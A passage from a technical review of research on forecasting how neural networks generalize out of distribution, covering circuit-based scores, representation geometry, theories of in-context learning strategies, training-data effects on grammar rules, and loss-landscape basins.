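A more direct test is to check whether a circuit from one task works on another. Kisako and colleagues run a model on one task with only the other task's circuit intact, replacing the signals on all other connections with those from an input that has a different answer. For example, if the model's preference for the right answer is normally 4, falls to 0 on the other input, and is 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference.

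*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. The median overlap was 0.54 in these pairs, 0.55 in pairs where only one circuit transferred, and 0.45 where neither did. So low overlap was a weak sign that neither circuit would transfer, and high overlap didn't show whether both would or only one. Low overlap also doesn't prove that two circuits compute different things, since Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation.

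### Combining familiar parts in new ways

Someone who knows what "jump twice" and "turn" mean can understand "turn twice" without having heard it before. This is **compositional generalization**, and accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to it. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) cites results on COGS, a benchmark about sentence meaning, where transformers scored 96% to 99% on in-distribution sentences but only 16% to 35% on out-of-distribution ones.

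Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 workshop paper, *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, proposes predicting this kind of generalization from a **compositional modularity index**. The index uses activation patching to measure how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. It should be high if replacing "jump" with "turn" changes the representations in much the same way whether the next word is "twice" or "thrice".

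They prove that if the index is at least *M*₀ on the training data, then

OOD gap ≤ ID gap + *C*(1 − *M*₀) + statistical terms.

A gap is how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data, and *C* is a constant. The result concerns new combinations of parts that the model saw in training, so it does not cover unfamiliar words. How useful it is depends on *C*. With an index of 0.9, the middle term adds at most 10 percentage points if *C* is 1, but 50 points if *C* is 5. A model with a low index may still generalize well, because the formula sets only an upper limit.

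In experiments with four types of Transformer on COGS and SCAN, a benchmark of commands like "jump twice", the index correlated at 0.94 with OOD accuracy. This is much higher than the correlations for arithmetic overlap. But one of the four types was designed to be modular, and the index rose earlier in training in types that favor modularity, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between architectures that a developer would already know about. A harder test would be to rank copies of one architecture trained with different random seeds.

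In *The Spurious Composition Problem*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove that a model can combine parts without any loss of accuracy only if its representation of each part reveals nothing about the parts that usually appear with it. They also prove that standard training on realistic data always leaves some of this information in the representations.

An and Du measure something similar without looking for a circuit. They train a small network to predict a model's representation of "jump twice" from its representation of "jump", and do the same for other words. If the predictions are accurate, the model represents "twice" in much the same way whatever word it modifies. In small Transformers trained on commands with varying amounts of random noise, the prediction error accounted for 73% of the variation in OOD accuracy. But noise increased the error, so the amount of noise might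 have predicted accuracy just as well.

They also trained models with a penalty on this error, which reduced it and modestly improved OOD accuracy (*p* = 0.023). This is some evidence that how a model represents combinations affects how well it generalizes to new ones.

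## Can internal measures pick the more robust image classifier?

A developer choosing between image classifiers needs to know which will be most accurate on the new images, but not which rule each one follows. In-distribution (ID) accuracy often predicts this well, so it is the baseline for other measures. Researchers have recently proposed measures based on the shape of a network's activations and on its circuits.

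### The shape of a class

Chou and colleagues look at a network's second-to-last layer, whose activations the final layer uses to choose a class. Each image's activations there define a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the images of each class, such as cats or trucks, form a cloud of points. The researchers call measurements of these clouds geometric markers and compute them from ID images only.

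One marker, **effective dimension**, measures how many directions a cloud varies in. It is similar to a simpler measure, the participation ratio, but gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. If λ*ᵢ* is the variance of the cloud along its *i*-th main direction, the participation ratio is (Σλ*ᵢ*)²/Σλ*ᵢ*². A cloud with variances of 5 and 5 has a ratio of 100/50, or 2. With variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variation lies along one line.

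The other marker, **effective utility**, ranges from 0 to 1. It is low when the network has squeezed the images of a class closer together than necessary to separate them from other classes.

Both markers come from a theory about how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Projecting the clouds into a random space with fewer dimensions is like casting their shadows on a wall, and with too few dimensions the shadows overlap. The smallest number of dimensions at which the classes stay separable at least half the time is

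*N*_crit = *P* · *D* / (*Ψ* · (1 + 1/*R*²)).

Here *P* is the number of classes, *D* the effective dimension, *Ψ* the effective utility and *R* the spread of the clouds relative to their centers. For two classes with *D* = 10, *Ψ* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, this gives 20/1.8, or about 11. Lowering *D* to 8 gives about 9, so the classes become easier to separate.

A low dimension therefore helps with the familiar classes, but Chou and colleagues suspect it hurts with unfamiliar ones, because the network has kept only the few features needed for the familiar classes.

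To test this, the researchers trained several types of network on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, random seed and training algorithm. All the networks scored above 99% on the training data and between 88% and 95% on the in-distribution test data. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations to recognize the categories of CIFAR-100, none of which are in CIFAR-10.

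"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) here means new classes, not familiar classes in a new setting, so the forecast is of how useful the network's features will be for another task. Networks with a lower effective dimension and utility generally did worse on the new classes. This held across architectures and training algorithms, while in-distribution accuracy was only weakly and inconsistently related to OOD accuracy. The participation ratio also predicted OOD accuracy well.

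The markers did not help with every shift. ID accuracy was the best predictor of how well the networks handled the original ten classes with added noise, fog and other corruptions. A high dimension is a good sign only among trained networks with similar ID accuracy, since an untrained network has a very high dimension but generalizes poorly.

### Older and newer weights

Chou and colleagues next tried the markers on 20 architectures from the PyTorch software library, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. The library offers two sets of weights for each, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers predicted that one set would do better on new classes if both its markers were higher by more than the estimation error, and otherwise made no prediction. They then trained linear classifiers on nine other datasets. These are some of the results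 for one architecture, RegNet_Y (1.6GF):

| | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Effective utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy on car models | 53.9% | 40.6% |
| Accuracy on aircraft models | 42.8% | 25.9% |
| Accuracy on pet breeds | 92.3% | 93.1% |

Someone who chose the newer weights for their ImageNet accuracy would gain a little on pets and lose a lot on cars and aircraft.

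The markers gave a prediction for 14 architectures and were right in 92 of the 126 comparisons for these architectures, or 73%. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for ID accuracy, but that figure corresponds to 67 of all 180 comparisons, including those where the markers gave no prediction. In their results, ID accuracy was right in 40 of the same 126 comparisons, or 32%.

A tougher baseline is to always choose the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers pointed to the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their whole advantage over this baseline comes from the other one, Wide ResNet, where they pointed to the newer weights and were right on eight of nine datasets. Nobody would have known in advance to prefer the older weights, so the markers did provide useful information, but it may largely reflect how the newer weights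 were trained. The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, because eight of the 14 architectures belong to a single family, RegNet.

For the other six architectures, the markers gave no prediction, and the newer weights did better about half the time. That is encouraging, because a predictor should abstain when neither option is clearly better. The markers did badly on the two largest vision Transformers, where they were right on only one of the nine datasets for one model and four for the other.

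Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on this particular pair. When the researchers retrained the entire network on flowers or cars instead of freezing it, it ended up about equally accurate with either set of weights, although it sometimes learned faster at first with the older ones.

### Comparing circuits between familiar domains

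Banerjee and colleagues compare circuits rather than activations, because two networks can produce the same activations through different connections, and perhaps only one of them will still work after the data shifts. They reason that a robust classifier should use much the same circuit for dogs in photos as for dogs in paintings, and a different one for horses.

Their **Circuit Alignment Score** (CAS) starts with a table of similarities between 0 and 1, where *S*ᵢⱼ compares the circuit for class *i* in one domain with the circuit for class *j* in another. With *c* classes, the score is the average similarity for matching classes minus the average for different classes:

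CAS = (1/*c*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢᵢ − (1/(*c*(*c* − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} *S*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose there are only two classes, with these similarities:

| | Dogs in paintings | Horses in paintings |
|---|---|---|
| **Dogs in photos** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Horses in photos** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The matching classes average 0.85 and the different ones 0.25, so the score is the difference, 0.60. The score would fall if the dog circuit changed more between photos and paintings, which Banerjee and colleagues call circuit drift. It would also fall if the circuits for dogs and horses became more alike, which they call circuit entanglement.

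The method needs labeled images from several familiar domains, although the researchers describe it as a prediction from weights alone. To predict accuracy on the sketches in the PACS collection, they train a model on its photos, paintings and cartoons, find a circuit for every class in each domain, and average the scores over pairs of domains. They need no sketches because they assume that a model with stable circuits across familiar domains will also handle a new one well. With only one familiar domain, circuits can't be compared across domains, and the rank correlation between CAS and OOD accuracy was only about 0.4 to 0.5.

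To find the circuits, the researchers freeze a network pretrained on ImageNet, insert small modules called adapters after some of its later layers, and train the adapters and a final classifier. They then set each adapter unit to zero, measure how much the output for the correct class changes, and keep the 30 most influential units per layer. They connect two units if zeroing the earlier one changes the activation of the later one.

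This takes about 2,400 runs per class for a vision Transformer and more than 6,000 for a ResNet-50. The circuits consist entirely of adapter units, except in vision Transformers, where they also include attention heads. A developer with a finished classifier would therefore have to first add and train adapters, and the score would apply to the modified model.

### How well the alignment score ranks models

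Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 models, combining four architectures, four training methods and three regularization settings. The table shows the internal measures' rank correlations with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on PACS and two larger benchmarks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of activations are arranged, was the best of the three representational similarity measures they tried.

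| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ID accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The fairest baseline for CAS is ID accuracy, which also uses only familiar images. CAS did clearly better, though the practical gain may be smaller than the correlations suggest. To be sure of including the best model for cartoons, a developer would have to test the top five models by CAS or the top seven by ID accuracy.

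Some of the correlation reflects the training method. Models trained with invariant risk minimization, which pushes a model to rely on features that work the same way in every training domain, tended to have higher scores and higher OOD accuracy than models trained the ordinary way. A developer already knows how each candidate was trained, but CAS also ranked architectures well when the training method was the same (0.89 to 0.96), so it must capture something else too. The study did not rank copies of a model that differed only in their random seeds.

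The researchers also had to choose how many units to keep in each layer. They used 30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, the values that gave the highest correlation with OOD accuracy on each benchmark. Someone facing new data would not have the OOD labels needed to choose this way, so the researchers suggest keeping the smallest number of units that preserves nearly all of the model's accuracy. On PACS, any number from 10 to 164 gave a correlation of at least 0.79, so a poor choice would probably still give a better predictor than ID accuracy.

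The source of the OOD accuracies is less clear. The main text describes testing each model on the domain left out of training, but a footnote attributes the accuracies to an existing repository.

### What the ranking theorem assumes

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a theorem about ranking models. Suppose two models' average scores over all possible domains differ by *m*, and the difference varies from domain to domain with a standard deviation of *σ*. If we estimate the scores from *M* randomly drawn domains, then

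probability of ranking the two models in the wrong order ≤ *σ*²/(*Mm*²).

If *m* and *σ* are both 0.1, the probability is at most 1/3 with three domains and 1/10 with ten. More domains therefore make the ranking by CAS more reliable.

To get from this to a ranking by accuracy, the researchers assume that a model with higher OOD accuracy than another also has a higher average CAS. The theorem shows that enough domains will reveal the true order of the scores, but not whether that order matches the order of accuracies, which is what a developer needs to find out. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the assumption instead of proving it, and a correlation of 0.88 means that it holds only approximately.

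The paper proves that if a model is perfectly accurate in every domain, its circuits for the same class must share a common part across domains, and its circuits for different classes must be distinguishable. But circuits that meet these conditions don't guarantee accuracy. If cows stand on grass in all the training photos, paintings and cartoons, a classifier could recognize them by the grass, using the same grass-detecting circuit in all three domains and a different circuit for horses. It would get a high score but fail on cows at the beach. The three benchmarks mostly change the style of the images, so they are not a strong test of this kind of failure.

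### Dependence on deeper layers

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) study vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They propose a measure for choosing a model before deployment, **dependency depth bias**, which compares how much a model's circuit depends on its deeper layers with how much it depends on its shallower ones. Unlike CAS, it is meant for a developer who has unlabeled images from the new domain.

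In their tests, models that depended more on deeper layers were generally more accurate on OOD data. One plausible reason is that early layers of image networks tend to respond to edges and textures, which change with an image's style. But *Layer by layer, module by module* found that distribution shift is the main reason deeper layers of pretrained vision Transformers can be less useful than middle ones. The two results are compatible, since one compares models and the other compares layers within a model, but they show that depth alone is not a reliable sign of robustness.

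Peng and colleagues report that their measure improved the correlation with OOD performance by an average of 13.4% over existing measures. Its advantage over ID accuracy is much smaller on PACS, where they trained models on one domain and tested them on each of the others. The 12 rank correlations in the supplement to *Inside-Out* average 0.88 for ID accuracy and 0.88, 0.88 and 0.90 for three versions of dependency depth bias. The best version beat ID accuracy in 10 of the 12 cases, but usually by less than 0.03. Its advantage was clearer in straight-line fits to OOD accuracy, where it explained 86% of the variation on average, compared with 77% for ID accuracy.

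The choice of models helped both predictors. On PACS, average OOD accuracy was 20% for models that started from random weights, 24% for models with one kind of pretraining, and 66% to 70% for models with four other kinds. A predictor can get a high correlation mostly by separating the two weak groups from the four strong ones, which a developer could do without any special measure.

Choosing among the strong groups is harder. Models pretrained on the largest version of ImageNet had the highest average ID accuracy (97%) but averaged only 68% on OOD data. Those pretrained on images and captions with OpenAI's CLIP method averaged 92% on ID data and 70% on OOD data. Correlations within these groups would be better evidence of whether dependency depth bias helps with the decisions developers face.

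### Watching for a change after deployment

Once a developer has chosen a model, the question is whether it still works as the incoming images change. Peng and colleagues' **circuit shift score** measures the distance between the model's circuit on familiar images and its circuit on new ones. One version lists the strength of every connection in each circuit and calculates

distance = 1 − (*e*₁ · *e*₂) / (‖*e*₁‖ ‖*e*₂‖),

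where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two lists. If three connections have strengths of 3, 4 and 0 on familiar images and 0, 4 and 3 on new ones, the distance is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. If the strengths merely double to 6, 8 and 0, the distance is zero, because this version ignores overall strength. Other versions compare the order of the strengths or the overall structure of the circuits.

The researchers tested a single model per dataset across many shifts, including tissue images from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years. On average, the score's correlation with performance was 34.1% higher than that of existing measures. The score therefore indicates when a model is likely to do worse, but not whether another model would do better.

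A developer needs a threshold to decide when a distance is cause for concern. Peng and colleagues set this threshold using a calibration set of images artificially altered with changes such as fog, blur and cartoon effects. The threshold may be wrong if the real shift is unlike any of these.

Banerjee and colleagues included both of Peng and colleagues' measures in their own comparison, applied to vision Transformers:

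| Measure | Rank correlation, PACS | Rank correlation, DomainNet | Average error in predicted accuracy, DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit shift score | 0.98 | 0.70 | 10.0 points |
| CAS | 0.91 | 0.74 | 4.4 points |
| Dependency depth bias | 0.89 | 0.63 | 4.5 points |

The circuit shift score did best on PACS, but it had the advantage of calibration data covering OOD conditions. On DomainNet, its accuracy estimates were off by more than twice as much as the others'.

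A change in the circuit is also an imperfect sign that a model will fail. The model might switch to other connections that work equally well, as language models sometimes do, which would cause a false alarm. It might also keep using the same circuit and still get the answers wrong.

### A strategy or only a sign of robustness?

The measures suit different situations partly because they need different data:

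| Measure | Data needed | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric markers | Labeled familiar images | Which network's features will work better for new classes |
| CAS | Labeled images from several familiar domains | Which model will be more accurate in a new domain |
| Dependency depth bias | Unlabeled images from the new domain | Which model will be more accurate in that domain |
| Circuit shift score | Familiar images, unlabeled new ones and a calibration set | Whether one model's accuracy has fallen |

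None of these measures identifies a strategy that would let us predict the model's answers. A low effective dimension suggests that a network relies on few features, but doesn't show whether those features are a cow's outline or the grass beneath it. CAS gives a little more detail because its similarity table shows which classes have similar circuits. For one weak model, the table paired dogs with horses and guitars with people. This suggests where mistakes may occur but doesn't explain what causes them.

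Circuits come from interventions, so they give causal information about which units affect the answers on the images used to find them. But circuit scores, like the geometric markers, are only correlated with OOD accuracy across models or datasets.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) comes closer to identifying a strategy. It ranks vision-language models, which process both images and text, by how much each relies on particular cues, and compares this with how the cues are expected to change in the new data. One cue is context, such as which objects usually appear together. If a kitchen photo shows a plate and a knife, a model that relies on context may report a fork that isn't there. This reliance helps where forks usually accompany plates and hurts where they don't, so the best model depends on the shift. A single robustness score that ignores the new data would favor the same model in both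 cases.

The drawback is that the developer must estimate the shift, though a small sample can be enough. On the study's constructed test sets, estimates from 20 items changed the chosen model in 3.8% of draws. Random errors in the estimates also did little harm, but a consistent overestimate of 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly doubled the average accuracy lost by not choosing the best model, to 2.8 percentage points.

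## Can training conditions or weights reveal a model's strategy?

A developer usually knows a model's training data and settings and has its weights, even if nobody has worked out what any part of the model does. In the parentheses study, settings such as depth and weight decay hardly helped predict which rule a model learned when it was trained with new settings. A theory of why training favors one strategy over another might predict a model's strategy even for settings nobody has tried.

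### Memorizing the training tasks or generalizing beyond them

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) presents such a theory for small Transformers that learn many related tasks. In one experiment, the tasks are *D* urns, each with its own random mix of several types of balls. For every training sequence, the researchers pick one urn and draw balls from it, putting each ball back, and the model has to predict the next ball from the ones before it. This requires in-context learning, which means adapting to the current sequence without changing the weights.

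There are two good strategies for this task:

- The **memorizing predictor** assumes that the balls come from one of the *D* training urns. It calculates how likely each urn is, given the balls so far, and averages their mixes accordingly.
- The **generalizing predictor** treats every mix as possible. If *k* of the first *t* balls are red and there are *m* types, it gives red a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*t* + *m*).

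Suppose there are two colors and two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. A new urn is 60% red, and 100 draws from it give 60 red and 40 blue balls. The memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 90% urn, so it gives red a probability of 90%. The generalizing predictor gives red 61/102, or about 60%. On the training urns, though, the memorizing predictor does better because it needs only a few draws to identify the urn, so in-distribution (ID) performance favors the strategy that fails on new urns.

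When Wurgaft and colleagues trained models on few urns, the models soon behaved like the memorizing predictor, while models trained on many urns behaved like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number, the models generalized at first and memorized later, so they got worse on new urns as training continued.

To explain this, the researchers treat a trained model as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + *e*^−η), where η is the logarithm of the odds in its favor:

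η = *γN*^(1−*α*) · Δ*L* − *C*, with *C* = ln 2 · (*K*_M^*β* − *K*_G^*β*).

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training sequences. *C* is a penalty for complexity. The researchers estimate the complexities *K*_M and *K*_G as the compressed size of the code and data each predictor needs. The memorizing predictor has to store every urn, so its penalty grows with *D*. The values of *α*, *β* and *γ* come from fitting the formula to the outputs of trained models.

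To see how the odds change, take the invented values *α* = 0.5, *γ* = 1, Δ*L* = 0.05 and *C* = 10:

| Training steps | Loss term | η | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

The model uses the simpler strategy early in training because there is little evidence against it, and switches to the more accurate one once that strategy's accumulated advantage exceeds the penalty. The switch comes at *N* = (*C*/(*γ*Δ*L*))^(1/(1−*α*)), which is 40,000 steps here. If adding urns doubles the penalty to 20, the switch comes at 160,000 steps. Adding urns also shrinks Δ*L*, because a large collection of urns contains a close match for almost any mix, and this delays the switch further. If Δ*L* is close enough to zero, the model may never switch in practice.

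The researchers fitted the three numbers using checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from 11 training runs. The formula then predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly, including for combinations of *N* and *D* not used in the fitting. They repeated this with networks of different widths, other sequence lengths and two other kinds of task, making 72 comparisons in total. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97 for the urns. For a task where the model must work out a linear equation from examples, the formula explained 97% of the variation.

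It also predicted that the time until the switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of urns. This held for most of the range, but the last two switches the researchers observed did not fit the predicted curve well.

The main limitation for forecasting is that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. A model that is 99% memorizing on familiar urns should be wrong about new ones, but they leave out-of-distribution (OOD) data for later work. Researchers must also specify the candidate strategies in advance, and two may not be enough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four strategies for a task where each symbol depends on the previous one. The model can memorize or generalize, and it can do either using the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs.

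The formula doesn't show what happens inside the model either. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), most explanations of the late switch involve competing circuits for memorizing and generalizing, while Wurgaft and colleagues explain it using only a weighted average of outputs. A forecaster can use that average without knowing which explanation is right.

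*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) reaches a similar result for a model that learns a fixed set of topics, each with its own word frequencies. Its theory predicts that the general strategy appears early and the specialized one appears only after the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generates the data. With 1,000 topics and a 50-word vocabulary, that would be roughly 50,000 tokens. After that, loss on the training topics keeps falling while loss on new topics rises.

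### How training data selects a grammar rule

Models trained to turn statements into questions can learn to move the first auxiliary (the linear rule) or the main one (the hierarchical rule). Qin and colleagues tested how the rest of the training data affects which rule the models learn. They also trained the models to copy statements unchanged. Copying doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so the researchers could change the copied statements freely and both rules would still fit every training question.

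Some of the statements had **center embedding**, where one clause interrupts another, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." In others, the extra clause came at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." The researchers trained 50 models on each version of the data. None of the 50 trained without center embedding learned the hierarchical rule, but models strongly favored that rule when all the copied statements had center embedding. One explanation is that a model can predict a verb from nearby words unless a clause separates the verb from its subject, in which case the model has to track which subject belongs to which verb.

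The variety of sentence structures among the center-embedded statements also mattered. With fewer than five structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, OOD accuracy tended to swing during training, and with 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. A developer could check both properties before training.

But when the data are mixed, they determine only how likely a model is to learn each rule. With 10% of the copied statements favoring the linear rule, some stable runs learned the linear rule and others the hierarchical one, depending on the random seed. Finding out which rule a particular model learned therefore requires examining that model, even when the data are fully known.

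Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, explain the preference for hierarchy by a trade-off much like the one for urns. They studied a simpler task, choosing the verb in sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swims". The verb agrees with "zebra" under the hierarchical rule and with "yaks", the most recent noun, under the linear one. The researchers wrote a grammar for each rule and scored it by adding the logarithms of two probabilities. One is higher for simpler grammars, and the other is higher for grammars that fit the training sentences better. They also scored a plain list of the training sentences and a grammar that lets any type of word follow any other:

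| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of sentences | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

Totals closer to zero are better. With 120 types of sentence, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but needs many more rules, so the hierarchical grammar has the best total. Transformers trained on those sentences almost always produced the hierarchical verb when the linear and hierarchical rules gave different verbs. With 12 types, the any-order grammar has the best total, and the Transformers produced the hierarchical verb in about half of such cases.

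The scores match the models' behavior in both cases, but this covers only two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation. The training objective also matters. Of the five they compared, only language modeling, which trains the model to predict every word of the text, consistently led to hierarchical generalization across their tasks. Several others, such as predicting only the question and not the statement before it, often failed to.

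The researchers also found that one model can contain both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule. They removed attention heads from a model trained to form questions and isolated one part that followed the hierarchical rule perfectly and another that followed the linear rule. Both parts remained for most of training, even as the whole model moved toward the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, they no longer found a part that followed the linear rule.

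### When the strategy changes during training

The amount of training can also affect which rule a model learns. Earlier researchers had concluded that ordinary Transformers don't learn hierarchical rules on these tasks, reporting OOD accuracies below 20%. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained for much longer and reached an average of 80%. The earlier studies had ended training when ID accuracy stopped rising, but the improvement in OOD accuracy came long after that point. Murty and colleagues called this **structural grokking**, after "grokking", the name for a network's sudden success on test data long after it has memorized its training data.

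Models of intermediate depth made the switch most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. The researchers looked for an internal measure that would identify the best depth. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention increased during training at every depth, so neither distinguished the best one. A third measure, how closely a tree-shaped calculation can approximate the model's own, was highest at the best depth. They calculated it from training sentences, so it requires no OOD data, but compared only three depths per task.

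Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between parts of the data that favor different rules. Without such competition, their models learned one rule or the other immediately.

A large language model's strategy may change many times during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of the open model OLMo3-32B on prompts with a misleading pattern. In one prompt, the example sums have the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model then has to solve a sum whose answer breaks the pattern. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

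This is a serious problem for any forecast based on the length of training, and it is very different from the single smooth switch in the urn task. Finding a model's strategy on one dataset also does not reveal its strategy on others. Across checkpoints, accuracies on two sets of movie reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the data in each stretch of training determine which strategy the model uses. In a small trial, they continued training one checkpoint on data that had coincided with one strategy in the original run, either calculating or copying the pattern. This kept the model on the intended strategy, while a model trained on randomly chosen data kept switching. So the training data may predict a large model's strategy, but only if someone has already measured the effects of different parts of the data.

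### Basins that match heuristics

When copies trained on the same data follow different rules, their weights may show which copies belong together. Each possible setting of a network's weights has some loss on a given dataset. Researchers picture these losses as a landscape in which low-lying regions, called **basins**, contain the good models. To check whether models *A* and *B* are in the same basin, they mix the weights in different proportions, such as 90% *A* and 10% *B*, and test each mixture. The **barrier height** is the most by which the loss rises above a straight line between the two models' own losses:

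barrier(*A*, *B*) = max over *α* of [*L*(*αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*) − *αL*(*A*) − (1 − *α*)*L*(*B*)].

Here *α* runs from 0 to 1. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter measure, the **convexity gap**, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the path. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points along the path are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The barrier between the endpoints is 0.1, but the barrier between the second and fourth points is 0.2, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

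They calculated this gap for every pair of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned, using ID examples. The models fell into two clusters, which differed much more on HANS than on ID data:

| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ID accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on HANS pairs where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

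Models in the smaller cluster behave as if word order hardly matters. Those in the larger cluster rely less on word overlap, but they tend to predict that a sentence implies any clause it contains. That heuristic fails on "If the doctor left, the lawyer stayed", which doesn't imply "The doctor left". Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster syntax-aware because the heuristic requires some sensitivity to sentence structure.

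A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than **sharpness** did. Sharpness measures how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly, and some researchers expect models with low sharpness to generalize better. The ordinary distance between two models' weights also produced clear clusters that predicted HANS accuracy, and calculating it doesn't require any data. But with either method, someone has to test at least a few of a cluster's members on data like HANS to learn what the cluster's strategy is.

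ID accuracy could account for part of the result. The clusters' average ID accuracies differ by only half a percentage point, but that is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, while the gap on HANS is 1.9 times. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that cluster membership is related to ID performance, but they argue that the clusters overlap less on HANS. Even the best of the 12 models is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average there, compared with 1.0 on ID data. They also point out that models that avoid the clause heuristic tend to have lower ID accuracy, which would be odd if one cluster were better at everything. These points make a difference in strategy plausible, but comparing their predictor with ID accuracy would have been more useful than comparing it with sharpness.

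In a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the clusters were again clear, but their average OOD scores were only 0.436 and 0.424. During fine-tuning, models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those near the center of either cluster became more firmly part of it. A developer might therefore identify a bad strategy early and stop the run. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports that copies of an image classifier trained separately after a short period of shared training end up in the same basin, so the basin seems to be set early in training.

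RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer, did better on HANS and showed no clear clusters. The clusters also largely disappeared in BERT when the researchers trained the new classifier on top before fine-tuning the rest of the model.

### What a barrier can and cannot show

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) give a more general account in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They call two models **mechanistically similar** if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. For example, a model that recognizes animals by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because changing the background affects only the second model's performance. They conjecture that models separated by a barrier are not mechanistically similar, which they prove for a simple network and support with experiments on larger ones.

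Some of these experiments used photos with a small added box whose position indicated the right category. There was always a barrier of higher loss on the straight path between the weights of a network that relied on the box and those of a network that had never seen it, although a curved path with low loss connected them.

Next, they tried to cure networks of relying on the box by fine-tuning them on 2,500 photos without it. With a small or medium learning rate, meaning small or medium adjustments at each step, the networks usually stayed connected to their old versions and kept relying on the box. The researchers then designed a method that rewards the network for putting a barrier between itself and its old version, and for representing photos with and without the box alike. These are the accuracies for networks that had originally trained with the box in 60% of their photos:

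| Test photos | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, but a photo of something else | 83.4% | 8.8% |

Accuracy on clean photos would not have shown that ordinary fine-tuning had failed. The barrier alone did not correct the failure; both parts of the method were necessary.

The conjecture holds in only one direction, because models without a barrier between them can still use different features. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal in the training data, a model that outputs *x*₁, a model that outputs *x*₂ and every mixture of the two are all perfect there, so no barrier separates them. They give different outputs when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ. Lubana and colleagues consider such exceptions mainly theoretical, and expect them when the two features are about equally complex.

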